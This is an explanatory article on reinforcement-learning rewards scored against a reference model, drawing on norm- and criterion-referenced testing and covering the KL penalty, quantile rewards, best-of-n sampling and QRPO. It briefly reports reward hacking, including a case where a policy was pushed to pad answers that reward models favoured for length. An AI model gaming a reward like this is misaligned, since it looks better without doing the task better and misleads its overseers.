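# Norm-referenced rewards and ceiling effects: can a reward measured against a reference model train a better one?

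## How a model is trained against a reference model

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it slightly so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these methods late in training, after a model has learned to continue text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining) and to answer requests by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The scores add information that imitation doesn't provide about which of two acceptable answers is better.

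In many of these methods, the score, or a penalty subtracted from it, depends on a second model. This reference model is often an earlier copy of the model being trained. Comparing a model with its earlier self is easy and does not require defining a perfect answer, so it is appealing for open-ended work such as writing. It is less clear how useful the comparison is once the model has become much better than the copy.

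### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Running the model draws one answer at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. Researchers call the rule that assigns the probabilities the policy, and also use the word for the model being trained.

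In each training step, the training program takes a request, or prompt, from a large stock and has the policy write several outputs. A judge, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, gives each output a score, which is its reward. The training program then averages the rewards for that prompt and adjusts the policy's parameters so that outputs above the average become a little more probable and outputs below it a little less. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the adjustment as the product of the direction in which to move the parameters to make an output more likely and a number for how good that output was. A training run repeats the step over thousands or even millions of batches of prompts.

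Suppose the policy writes four reports on the same question and the judge gives them 7, 5, 5 and 3 points. The average is 5, so the scores differ from it by +2, 0, 0 and −2. These differences, called advantages, drive the update. The best report becomes more probable, the worst becomes less probable, and the two in the middle have no effect. A judge that gave every report 10 more points would have produced the same advantages and the same update. Subtracting the average makes each step much less noisy without changing the direction in which the model moves on average over many samples.

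Training algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in the early ChatGPT period, trains an additional large network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common for training models to reason, uses the mean reward of a group of outputs to the same prompt and usually divides each reward's difference from that mean by the group's standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's popularity partly to the memory it saves by dropping the additional network.

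Whatever the algorithm, the policy learns from differences in reward. If all the outputs in a GRPO group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, therefore distinguishes the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, from the trainable rate, the share that an update can use. A group in which every attempt succeeds raises the pass rate, but an update can't use any of its attempts.

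The training loop also depends on what the policy writes. Shen and colleagues explain that the training objective weights each output's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. An excellent report that the policy never writes earns no reward, and no update directly makes it more likely.

### Judges and reward models

For some tasks, the judge can be a simple program that compares the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a set of tests on a piece of code. No such program exists for the quality of a report, and people cannot read millions of outputs fast enough to score them during training.

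Developers usually score outputs with a reward model, which they train to predict human judgements. They show people pairs of outputs to the same prompt, record which output each person prefers, and fit a network to give the preferred output the higher score. Training a language model to earn higher scores from this reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons in which the probability that a judge prefers output $i$ to output $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores: $P(i \succ j) = 1/(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)})$. Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output about a 73 per cent chance and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Adding a hundred points to every score would change none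 of these probabilities, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

Developers can also skip the reward model and give an existing language model the prompt, the outputs and instructions for assessing them. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, distinguishes pointwise scoring, which scores each output by itself, from pairwise scoring, which compares two outputs. A Bradley–Terry reward model combines elements of both, because it learns from pairwise comparisons but then scores one output at a time.

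### The KL penalty

A reward model is an approximation, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find its errors. Reward hacking means gaining reward through flaws in the scoring without doing the intended task better. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a Chinese language model, describes an ordinary case in which the reward models preferred longer answers whether or not the reasoning was better, which gave the policy an incentive to pad its answers.

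The common safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the resulting objective in its standard form, which amounts to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is computed by taking outputs that the policy generates, dividing the probability of each under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

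The logarithm keeps the penalty small for small departures from the reference model and makes it large, but not prohibitive, for large ones. For an output that the policy produces 2 times in 100, the penalty is about 0.7 times $\beta$ if the reference model would produce it once in 100 (a ratio of 2), and about 9.9 times $\beta$ if the reference model would produce it once in a million (a ratio of 20,000). Developers choose $\beta$. A large value keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it depart further to increase reward.

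*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists two purposes for the penalty, preserving what the reference model already knows and limiting reward hacking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best policy under this objective is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward outputs so, as a side effect, an output to which the reference model gives zero probability can never gain any. Language models seldom give a sequence of words a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty strongly discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model.

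According to Lambert, most RLHF training in 2026 still uses the penalty, but many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers have stopped using it.

### The roles of a reference model

The phrase "reference model" covers three roles, and a single model may fill all of them.

One role of the reference model is to serve as the starting point for training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the reference model as a frozen snapshot, typically of the policy after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The policy begins reinforcement learning as an exact copy of this snapshot.

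The KL penalty usually measures distance from the same snapshot, which is a convention of language-model training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the original PPO measured each update from the previous step's policy, so the reference point moved during training. RLHF almost always keeps it fixed at the initial fine-tuned model.

A reference model can also supply the outputs that the policy's outputs have to beat. A judge compares the two, and the reward depends on the result. Only this role, as the comparison group, makes a reward norm-referenced. The term comes from educational testing, where a norm-referenced score gives a person's standing relative to a group, and a criterion-referenced score gives what the person has achieved against a described standard, whatever others achieve. Using the reference model as an anchor does not make a reward norm-referenced.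 If developers give a policy one point for each correct sum and penalize it for straying from its starting point, each point still represents a correct sum.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained a model to search the web and write reports, using a separate model as the reference. For each open-ended task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, wrote a reference report. A judge model read this report alongside the trained model's and scored each from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria. The reward for this part of training depended on how the two totals compared, and a report that matched the reference's total earned the maximum. The trained model started from a Qwen model, made by Alibaba, and training used no KL penalty, so Claude's reports served only as a comparison.

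The opponent can also be another output from the same policy, or a reference text. One set-up in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares each research report with the others that the policy has just written on the same question, and the report's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains a model for open-ended writing, uses a high-quality reference text as the opponent.

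Comparison can enter the training loop at two points. When the training program computes advantages, it always compares an output's reward with the policy's own average reward, even if the reward is just a count of correct sums. A norm-referenced reward adds an earlier comparison, in which the judge measures the output against the reference model.

### Reference answers as answer keys

Much of the literature also uses "reference" to mean a ground-truth answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward reference-based when the judge receives the question, the model's response and a ground-truth answer, and decides whether the response agrees with that answer. It contrasts this judgement of absolute correctness with the relative judgement of which response is better. Because the ground-truth answer serves as an answer key, a response can match it or fail to match it, but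 cannot surpass it.

Both uses can occur in a single training run. For scientific and factual questions, *MiniMax-M1* used a model to check whether each response agreed with the known answer. For creative writing and other tasks without a known answer, it used a good model-written answer to each prompt as the reference and scored the policy's output −1 if it was worse than the reference, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a mixture of fixed rules, a model that scores a response given a reference answer, and a reward model that works without one.

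Scoring the same output again with a reference of different quality shows whether the reference serves as an answer key or as an opponent. If it is an answer key to an arithmetic problem, the score should stay the same with any other correct key, even a clumsily worded one. A weaker opponent turns some losses into wins, although the output hasn't changed.

### A model that wins 99 times in 100

Suppose a company trains a model to write research reports and freezes a copy of it at the start. For every request, the model being trained (the policy) writes eight reports, and a judge compares each one with a new report from the frozen copy for the same request. A report earns 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The policy and the copy are identical at first, so the policy wins about half of the comparisons. Most groups of eight contain both winners and losers, so the policy has plenty to learn from.

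After some weeks, the policy wins 99 times in 100. If every report has the same independent chance of winning, all eight reports in a group win about 92 per cent of the time. If the losses cluster on a few hard requests, all eight win more often. A report that barely beats the copy earns 1, and so does a report that an expert would call the best ever written on its subject, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

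The answer depends partly on why progress has stopped, or seems to have stopped, and four limits are easy to confuse here.

- *What the policy can reach:* training reinforces only the kinds of report that the policy at least occasionally writes, so a better kind that it never writes stays out of reach however good the scoring is.
- *The reference ceiling:* the policy already beats nearly every report by the frozen copy, so a further improvement has almost no comparisons left to win.
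- *The criterion ceiling:* if the company grades reports on a rubric, a weighted list of explicit criteria, the reports may already meet every criterion on it.
- *The judge ceiling:* the judge can no longer tell which of two reports is better, even when one of them is.

A model can reach one of these limits while still far from the others. Reports that beat the frozen copy's 99 times in 100 may fail half the items on a demanding rubric. A judge who easily tells the new reports from the old ones may be unable to rank two of the new ones, and the company's 99 per cent would be the same whether or not the judge could.

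## Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

Educational testers ran into a version of the 99-in-100 problem around 1960, when some new teaching methods began to work for nearly every student. They had designed their tests to rank students, which is of little use when almost every mark is close to perfect. The terms they developed in response, and their arguments over those terms, apply to rewards with little change.

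### Glaser's distinction

Robert Glaser, an American psychologist, tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War. James Popham, later a leading advocate of Glaser's ideas, describes this in ASCD's article *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). Examiners interpreted each trainee's score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees, the norm group. Those scores covered the whole range, so the test clearly separated a trainee at the 98th percentile from one at the 30th. This suited the military, which had limited places and wanted to fill them with the best applicants.

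After the war, Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and must complete each step correctly before starting the next. Its designers revised the material until nearly every student learned it. The scores then bunched at the top of the scale, so comparing them became pointless.

In a short 1963 article, Glaser proposed a different way to interpret the scores. He wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard", as quoted in *Limited aspects of reality*, a paper on language testing (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013). Glaser's absolute standard was a description of what people can do. He pictured a line from no proficiency to perfect performance, with particular tasks defining each point, so a person's place on it does not depend on how many others have reached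 the same point. A year earlier, he and David Klaus had used the example of machinists, whose trade distinguishes apprentices, journeymen and masters by the jobs they can do.

### One class's marks, read three ways

Popham insists in the ASCD article that only the interpretation of a score, not the test itself, is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. A school district may write a mathematics test to find out which of three skills each pupil has mastered, and some years later publish tables that compare pupils with their predecessors. The questions stay the same, but the tables allow a norm-referenced interpretation of the scores as well as the original criterion-referenced one.

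Suppose five pupils spend a year learning to spell 250 difficult words. Their teacher tests them in September and again in June, each time on 50 words drawn at random from the list, and counts 45 correct words (90 per cent) as a pass.

| Pupil | September | June | Estimated share of the list | Place in class | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 45 | 49 | 98% | 1st | 4 |
| Ben | 38 | 48 | 96% | 2nd | 10 |
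| Chloe | 41 | 47 | 94% | 3rd | 6 |
| Daniel | 30 | 46 | 92% | 4th | 16 |
| Elif | 14 | 44 | 88% | 5th | 30 |

Daniel can spell about 92 per cent of the list, so he passes on a criterion-referenced reading, but he ranks fourth out of five on a norm-referenced one. In a class where nobody else spelled more than 40 words, the same paper would put him first, while his criterion-referenced score would stay the same.

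The criterion-referenced reading of a score also needs support. Linn (1980), in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, distinguishes the fact that someone answered 75 per cent of the questions on a test correctly from the inference that they could answer 75 per cent of all the questions in the domain. The inference requires a clear definition of the domain and a representative sample from it. A list of 250 words clearly defines a domain. Linn found few complete definitions outside narrow skills such as arithmetic, and nobody has written one for a good research report.

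The last column of the table supports a third reading, called ipsative after the Latin *ipse* (self). Wiliam, in *Assessing authentic tasks*, a paper from a 1993 symposium, traces the term to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who used it in 1944 for measurements scaled against other measurements of the same person. British educators later used it to mean a comparison with the person's own earlier performance. Elif is last in the class and misses the pass mark by one word, but she improved more than anyone else. Wiliam thinks such comparisons are arguably the most important part of what good teachers do daily.

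In practice, a reward for beating a frozen copy of the model from the start of training behaves more like a class ranking, although it looks ipsative because the copy is the model's earlier self. The word list provides a scale for measuring the size of Elif's gain, 30 words, but a win over the frozen copy shows only which of two reports ranked higher. The share of the copy's reports that a new report beats is a percentile rank, with the copy's reports as the norm group.

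### Questions that everyone answers correctly

In 1969, Popham and T. R. Husek worked out what Glaser's distinction meant for writing tests. An examiner who wants to rank people needs their scores to spread out. If a share $p$ of the group answers a question correctly, the variance of the marks on that question is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when half the group is right, about 0.02 when 98 per cent are, and zero when everyone is. Designers of ranking tests therefore try out their questions first and drop those that nearly everyone gets right.

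Dropping the items that everyone gets right would ruin a test of mastery. Suppose the whole class can spell 200 of the 250 words on a list, and the designer drops those 200. A pupil who knows them and half of the other 50 knows 90 per cent of the list, but scores only 50 per cent on the test. As teaching improved, the whole class would learn more of the words, and the designer would drop those too.

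Popham and Husek concluded that variability is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test, and that the usual statistics for judging a test could mislead people about it. Reliability, for example, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the spread of people's true scores and $\sigma_E$ the spread of the measurement errors. Take a test with a typical error of 2 points. In a mixed group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its reliability is 0.96. After a good course has reduced that standard deviation to 1 point, the reliability is 0.20, although the test measures each person as accurately as before. Much of the next decade's theory grew out of difficulties that Popham and Husek had raised, according to *Comments on criterion-referenced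 testing*, a review of six papers in the field.

Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, objected that this argument was about the wrong group. A question may show no variance in one class, but it must show some in the population the test was designed for. If nobody in that population could get it wrong, the answers give no information about anyone. Fulcher and Svalberg cite the 1974 reply to Woodson by Jason Millman and Popham for the view that variance is largely irrelevant when a score records whether someone has met the criterion, although the questions still have to separate people who have met it from people who haven't.

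The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Woodson's requirement concerns the whole population, taught and untaught, while Popham and Husek were defending the results of the taught class. A road-sign question that every well-taught learner answers correctly is a good question, because untaught learners would miss it. The two sides still disagree about questions that nobody would miss. Woodson's argument gives no reason to ask them, but an examiner who samples faithfully from a domain would include some, because they are part of what the learners can do.

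Reinforcement learning needs scores to vary among the outputs that the current policy has just written for one prompt, which is a narrower group than either side had in mind. If all of those outputs pass, it makes no difference that an earlier model would have failed. Developers can use tasks that a model always passes to certify that it can do them, but not to teach it by reward, unless it starts to fail some of them again. This holds for both criterion-referenced and norm-referenced rewards.

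### Glass and the arbitrary pass mark

The American education statistician Gene Glass made the best-known attack on criterion-referenced scores. In his monograph *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976; journal version 1978), he argued that nobody knew a non-arbitrary way to set a pass mark.

The word "criterion" was part of the trouble. Glaser had mostly used it to mean the described behaviour that gives a score its meaning. In his popular 1962 guide to writing teaching objectives, Robert Mager told teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for each one, such as spelling at least 80 per cent of the words correctly. Popham and Husek then defined a criterion as a performance standard in their 1969 paper, and many people came to think the pass mark was the criterion. Popham later conceded that the paper should have taken a clearer position.

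Glass showed how much the strictness of a pass mark depends on details that have little to do with competence. In a New Jersey assessment, seventh-grade pupils averaged 86 per cent on additions set out vertically and 46 per cent on those set out horizontally. An 80 per cent pass mark is therefore lenient or severe depending on the layout.

Barbara Andrew and James Hecht had eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination by two established methods. In Ebel's method, the judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate how many in each category a barely competent candidate would answer correctly. In Nedelsky's, they cross out the wrong answers that such a candidate could reject and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. Ebel's method gave a pass mark of 69 per cent and Nedelsky's gave 46 per cent. Glass calculated that if the candidates' scores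 were roughly normally distributed with a mean of 50 per cent, 7 per cent of them would pass by Ebel's method and 63 per cent by Nedelsky's.

Popham replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious, and most of the field adopted this view. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, develops it into an analogy with due process in law. The judges who set a standard follow a rational procedure that they set out in advance and can explain, and they don't claim to have discovered a true dividing line between the competent and the incompetent. Others answered Glass that a flawed standard is better than none.

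Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, thought that these replies did not answer much of the criticism. However careful the judges are, people just above the mark are almost indistinguishable from people just below it. A flawed standard is better than none only if somebody is going to make a pass-or-fail decision anyway and the standard's benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people. A licensing board has to make such a decision, but a developer training a model often doesn't. Glass objected only to the cut-off. He explicitly exempted tests that describe a domain and report how much of it someone has mastered, so his objection doesn't apply to a reward of one point for each correct sum, which needs no pass mark.

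If a developer turns a graded result into a pass or a fail, the pass mark also determines how much the policy can learn. Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for each prompt and each has the same independent chance of passing. If 7 per cent pass, as under the stricter of Glass's two pass marks, about 56 per cent of the groups contain no pass and contribute nothing to training. If 63 per cent pass, only about one group in forty is all passes or all fails. Unlike an examiner certifying surgeons, the developer can set the pass mark wherever it produces a useful mix of passes and fails.

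Glass proposed measuring change instead of absolute levels, since people who can't agree on what counts as good reading can usually agree that reading has improved. This is a fair argument for relative rewards in work such as writing, which has no satisfactory absolute scale. Glass admitted that measuring change only postpones the problem, because someone still has to decide how much improvement is enough.

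### Norms behind the criteria

William Angoff, of the American testing organization ETS, questioned how separate the two kinds of standard are. His *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT* (1974) discusses the frequent confusion between them. Wiliam attributes to this work the observation that norm-referenced assumptions underlie any criterion-referenced assessment.

In one of Glass's examples, California let students over 16 leave high school early if they passed an examination, with the passing score set at the median for graduating seniors. In another, Arizona required a reading level of 9.0 "grade-equivalent units", which is by definition the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it sounds like a description of how well a student reads. Shepard argues more generally that expectations of what a lawyer or a physician should know depend on what other lawyers and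 physicians have managed to learn, and that Einstein would not count as a genius if everyone could intuit relativity. Similarly, a developer who asks for five independent sources in a research report is probably relying on experience of other reports.

Wiliam accepts that any criterion leaves room for interpretation, but says that once people have settled on one, it does not change with the proportion of the population achieving it. Shepard defends the Californian pass mark on similar grounds. It came from a representative sample of seniors, and it would not move with the ability of whoever sat the examination on a given day. Angoff saw no conflict in reading SAT scores as both norm-referenced and criterion-referenced, and compared the SAT scale to the inch, which is useful because it is stable. An inch stays the same length even if people get taller. Norms can therefore supply a standard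 without making later scores depend on how other people do.

### How to classify a reward

*Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) remarked that definitions had multiplied so much that a single test could count as norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another. A reward can usually be classified by asking whether an output's score would change if the comparison group changed but the output did not. If it would, the reward is norm-referenced. Wiliam similarly suggests that an examination involves some norm-referencing if sabotaging the other candidates would be likely to help you.

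The question applies to the reward the judge gives, before the training program subtracts the group's average. If the judge rewards a report for beating one written by a frozen copy of the model, the reward is norm-referenced, because the same report might lose to a stronger model's.

A point for a correct sum is criterion-referenced because the score for an answer doesn't depend on what any other model can do. This is true even if the developer chose the sums because last year's model got them wrong, in which case norms influenced the choice, as Angoff would expect.

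A rubric derived from a reference model's answers is harder to classify. The reward it produces is criterion-referenced but has a normative origin, like the Californian pass mark. Suppose a developer has a strong model write three reports on a question, lists twenty facts and features that they contain, and gives the policy's report a point for each one it includes. A weaker model would have produced a different list and therefore different scores. But once the list is fixed, replacing the strong model does not change any scores, and any number of reports can earn all twenty points.

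The score becomes norm-referenced if the developer draws up a new list every week from the latest model's answers, because an unchanged report could then fall from 18 points to 12. The same happens if the developer keeps moving a pass mark so that half of the policy's outputs clear it, because those outputs are then the norm group. A report's score on a fixed list doesn't depend on the latest model's answers or the policy's other outputs, but a policy that covers all twenty points has reached the criterion ceiling.

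## Rewards that score a model against its reference

A company that compares its policy's reports with a frozen model's has to turn each comparison into a number. It can record a win or a loss, count how many points ahead the new report is, or rank the new report among the frozen model's. Only some of these rewards have a maximum.

### Five relative rewards

Suppose a reward model gives four of the frozen model's reports on a question 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and gives two of the policy's reports on the same question 5 and 8 points.

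| Reward | Norm group | 5-point report | 8-point report | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile reward | Reference outputs | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Chance of winning | Reference outputs | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| Margin over a 3-point reference report | That one report | 2 | 5 | As wide as the scores allow |
| Average log-odds of winning | Reference outputs | 2.5 | 5.5 | Unlimited |
| GRPO advantage | The policy's own current outputs | −1 | +1 | Limited by the group's size |

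The quantile reward is the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than the given output. Both new reports score higher than all four reference outputs, so both earn a reward of 1, and the reward doesn't reflect the 3-point gap between their scores.

In the second row, the judge sometimes prefers the lower-scoring report, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The 5-point report then beats the 4-point one only 73 per cent of the time, and its chance of winning averages 0.89 against the four. The policy's win rate is this chance averaged over prompts and the policy's outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) counts a tie as half a win, so any model has a win rate of 0.5 against itself. If the judge always prefers the higher-scoring report, the chance of winning equals the quantile, apart from ties.

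A score margin is the output's score minus the score of a reference output. It has no maximum unless the scores themselves have one or the developer caps the margin. Xie and colleagues capped it in *QUEST*, where a report only had to match the reference's total score to earn the full reward.

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so they are zero when winning and losing are equally likely and grow without limit as the chance of winning approaches 1.

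GRPO compares the two new reports with each other and leaves the frozen model out of the calculation. The reports average 6.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, so their advantages are −1 and +1. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6. Developers can also apply this step to any of the other four rewards.

### Log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that output $y$ beats output $y'$ are simply the difference between their scores:

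$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')}=r(y)-r(y').$$

Averaging the log-odds over the reference model's outputs gives $r(y)$ minus the reference's mean score. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that maximizing the average log-odds leads to the same policy as maximizing the score.

In the example, the reference's mean score is 2.5, so the two reports have log-odds of 2.5 and 5.5. Against a stronger model whose reports average 6 points, their log-odds would be −1 and 2. Both numbers fall by 3.5, and the training program removes that shift when it subtracts the average. The log-odds reward is therefore norm-referenced, because the same report gets a different score against a different reference group. But the choice of group has no effect on what the policy learns.

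This holds only if the Bradley–Terry model accurately describes the judges' preferences. Developers fit the model by choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, but *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that real preferences may not have the structure it assumes. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025), if judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C about 78 per cent of the time. Judges who notice accuracy in one pair and readability in another could easily break this rule.

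The model also has a problem when one output always wins, because the gap in score must then be infinite. In that case, the formula that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive for the best policy gives the losing output a probability of zero, no matter how large the KL penalty is.

In a small sample, an output can win every comparison by chance. One that people prefer 80 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of winning all of its first five. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the danger is greatest for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. In RLHF, the reward model's scores stay finite in practice.

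They also question how log-odds weight different improvements. Raising the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.33 per cent. They propose rewarding the chance of winning itself, which can't exceed 1.

### The best policy for a quantile reward

With a quantile reward, we can calculate exactly which policy training aims for and how often that policy wins. The derivation combines results from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024). It assumes that the judge always prefers the higher-scoring output and that ties are rare.

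Let $u$ be an output's quantile among the reference model's outputs. By definition, 30 per cent of those outputs have $u$ below 0.3, and the same holds for every other percentage. The reference model's quantiles are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like.

An output at quantile 0.8 beats a random reference output 80 per cent of the time. Averaging $u$ over a policy's outputs therefore gives the policy's win rate against the reference, which is 0.5 for the reference model itself.

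Training maximizes this average minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, set the same objective beside ordinary reward maximization, from which it differs only in replacing the score with the win rate. The best policy multiplies the probability of each reference output by a factor that depends on its quantile:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

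The normalizing constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other policy does better, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term subtracts a divergence that is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

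Averaging $u$ under the best policy gives its win rate $w$, and the KL divergence follows from it:

$$w=\frac1Z\int_0^1 u\,e^{u/\beta}\,du=\frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\beta}}-\beta,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{w}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

For $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203, the win rate is about 0.90 and the divergence is about 1.3 nats. The factor equals 1 at a quantile of 0.77, so only the top 23 per cent of reference outputs gain probability. The best reference outputs become ten times as probable, while an output at the median becomes about one-fifteenth as probable. About 63 per cent of the policy's outputs fall in the reference model's top tenth.

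| KL weight $\beta$ | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Quantile above which probability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.9 | 0.99 |

When $\beta$ is small, the win rate is close to $1-\beta$ and the divergence is close to $\log(1/\beta)-1$. Each tenfold cut in the loss rate therefore adds about 2.3 nats of divergence but raises the win rate by only a tenth as much as the previous cut did.

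Gui and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher win rate at the same divergence. Their formulas also give the same win rate and divergence for every prompt. The quantile keeps only the order of the reference reports, so training aims for the same shift towards the top whether the reports on a question are almost equally good or range from useless to excellent.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the win rate without training by using best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The opponent is one more output from the same model. Each of the $n+1$ outputs is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins one time in $n+1$, and best-of-$n$ sampling has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$.

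The same reasoning gives the divergence. The highest of $n$ independent, uniformly distributed quantiles has density $nu^{n-1}$ at quantile $u$, and the procedure multiplies the probability of an output at that quantile by the same factor. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the procedure's outputs gives $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

At $n=99$ the win rate is 0.99 and the divergence is 3.6 nats, almost the same as for the best policy with $\beta=0.01$. Increasing $n$ to 999 adds 0.009 to the win rate and about 2.3 nats to the divergence. The outputs may still improve noticeably. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 99 averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 999 about 3.2.

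*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the divergence formula, which many papers used as an exact result, is only an upper bound, and so is the formula for the win rate. Both are nearly exact when the reference model has very many possible outputs, each of them improbable. They are inaccurate for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", to which a model keeps giving the same few answers.

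Beirami and colleagues' simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With a large $n$, the procedure nearly always returns the better one. This at most doubles that output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The win rate never exceeds 0.75, because the reference model produces the same output half the time and each tie counts as half a win.

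The scores also have to be accurate. Sriraman and Block show that best-of-$n$ sampling with a well-chosen $n$ is close to optimal for win rate even with an imperfect reward model, but that a very large $n$ leads to reward hacking. As a developer draws more outputs, the highest-scoring one is more likely to rank first because of a scoring error.

### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

Matrenok and colleagues turned the quantile derivation into a training method, QRPO. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives a target for every single output:

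$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=u-\beta\log Z.$$

QRPO substitutes the current policy for $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The outputs can come from people, another model or an old data set, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones during training.

The same equation holds for ordinary scores, but then $Z$ is an average of exponentials dominated by rare, very high scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating $Z$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. Earlier methods avoid the problem by subtracting the equation for one output from the equation for another, which cancels $Z$. DPO learns only which of the two outputs is better, while REBEL learns the difference between their scores. Like DPO, SimPO works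 from preferences, but it adjusts for length. With quantiles, $Z$ is a known number, so QRPO needs no second output to cancel it. Before training, the developer draws between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt and scores them. The share of these that a training output equals or beats is used as its quantile.

The argument for scoring outputs one at a time is that a preference discards information. If two outputs are at quantiles 0.95 and 0.85 and $\beta=0.1$, QRPO's targets make the first about six times as probable as under the reference model and the second about twice as probable. A preference records only that the first is better, and DPO can widen the gap between them by lowering the probability of both. That shifts probability to other outputs, which may be worse than either.

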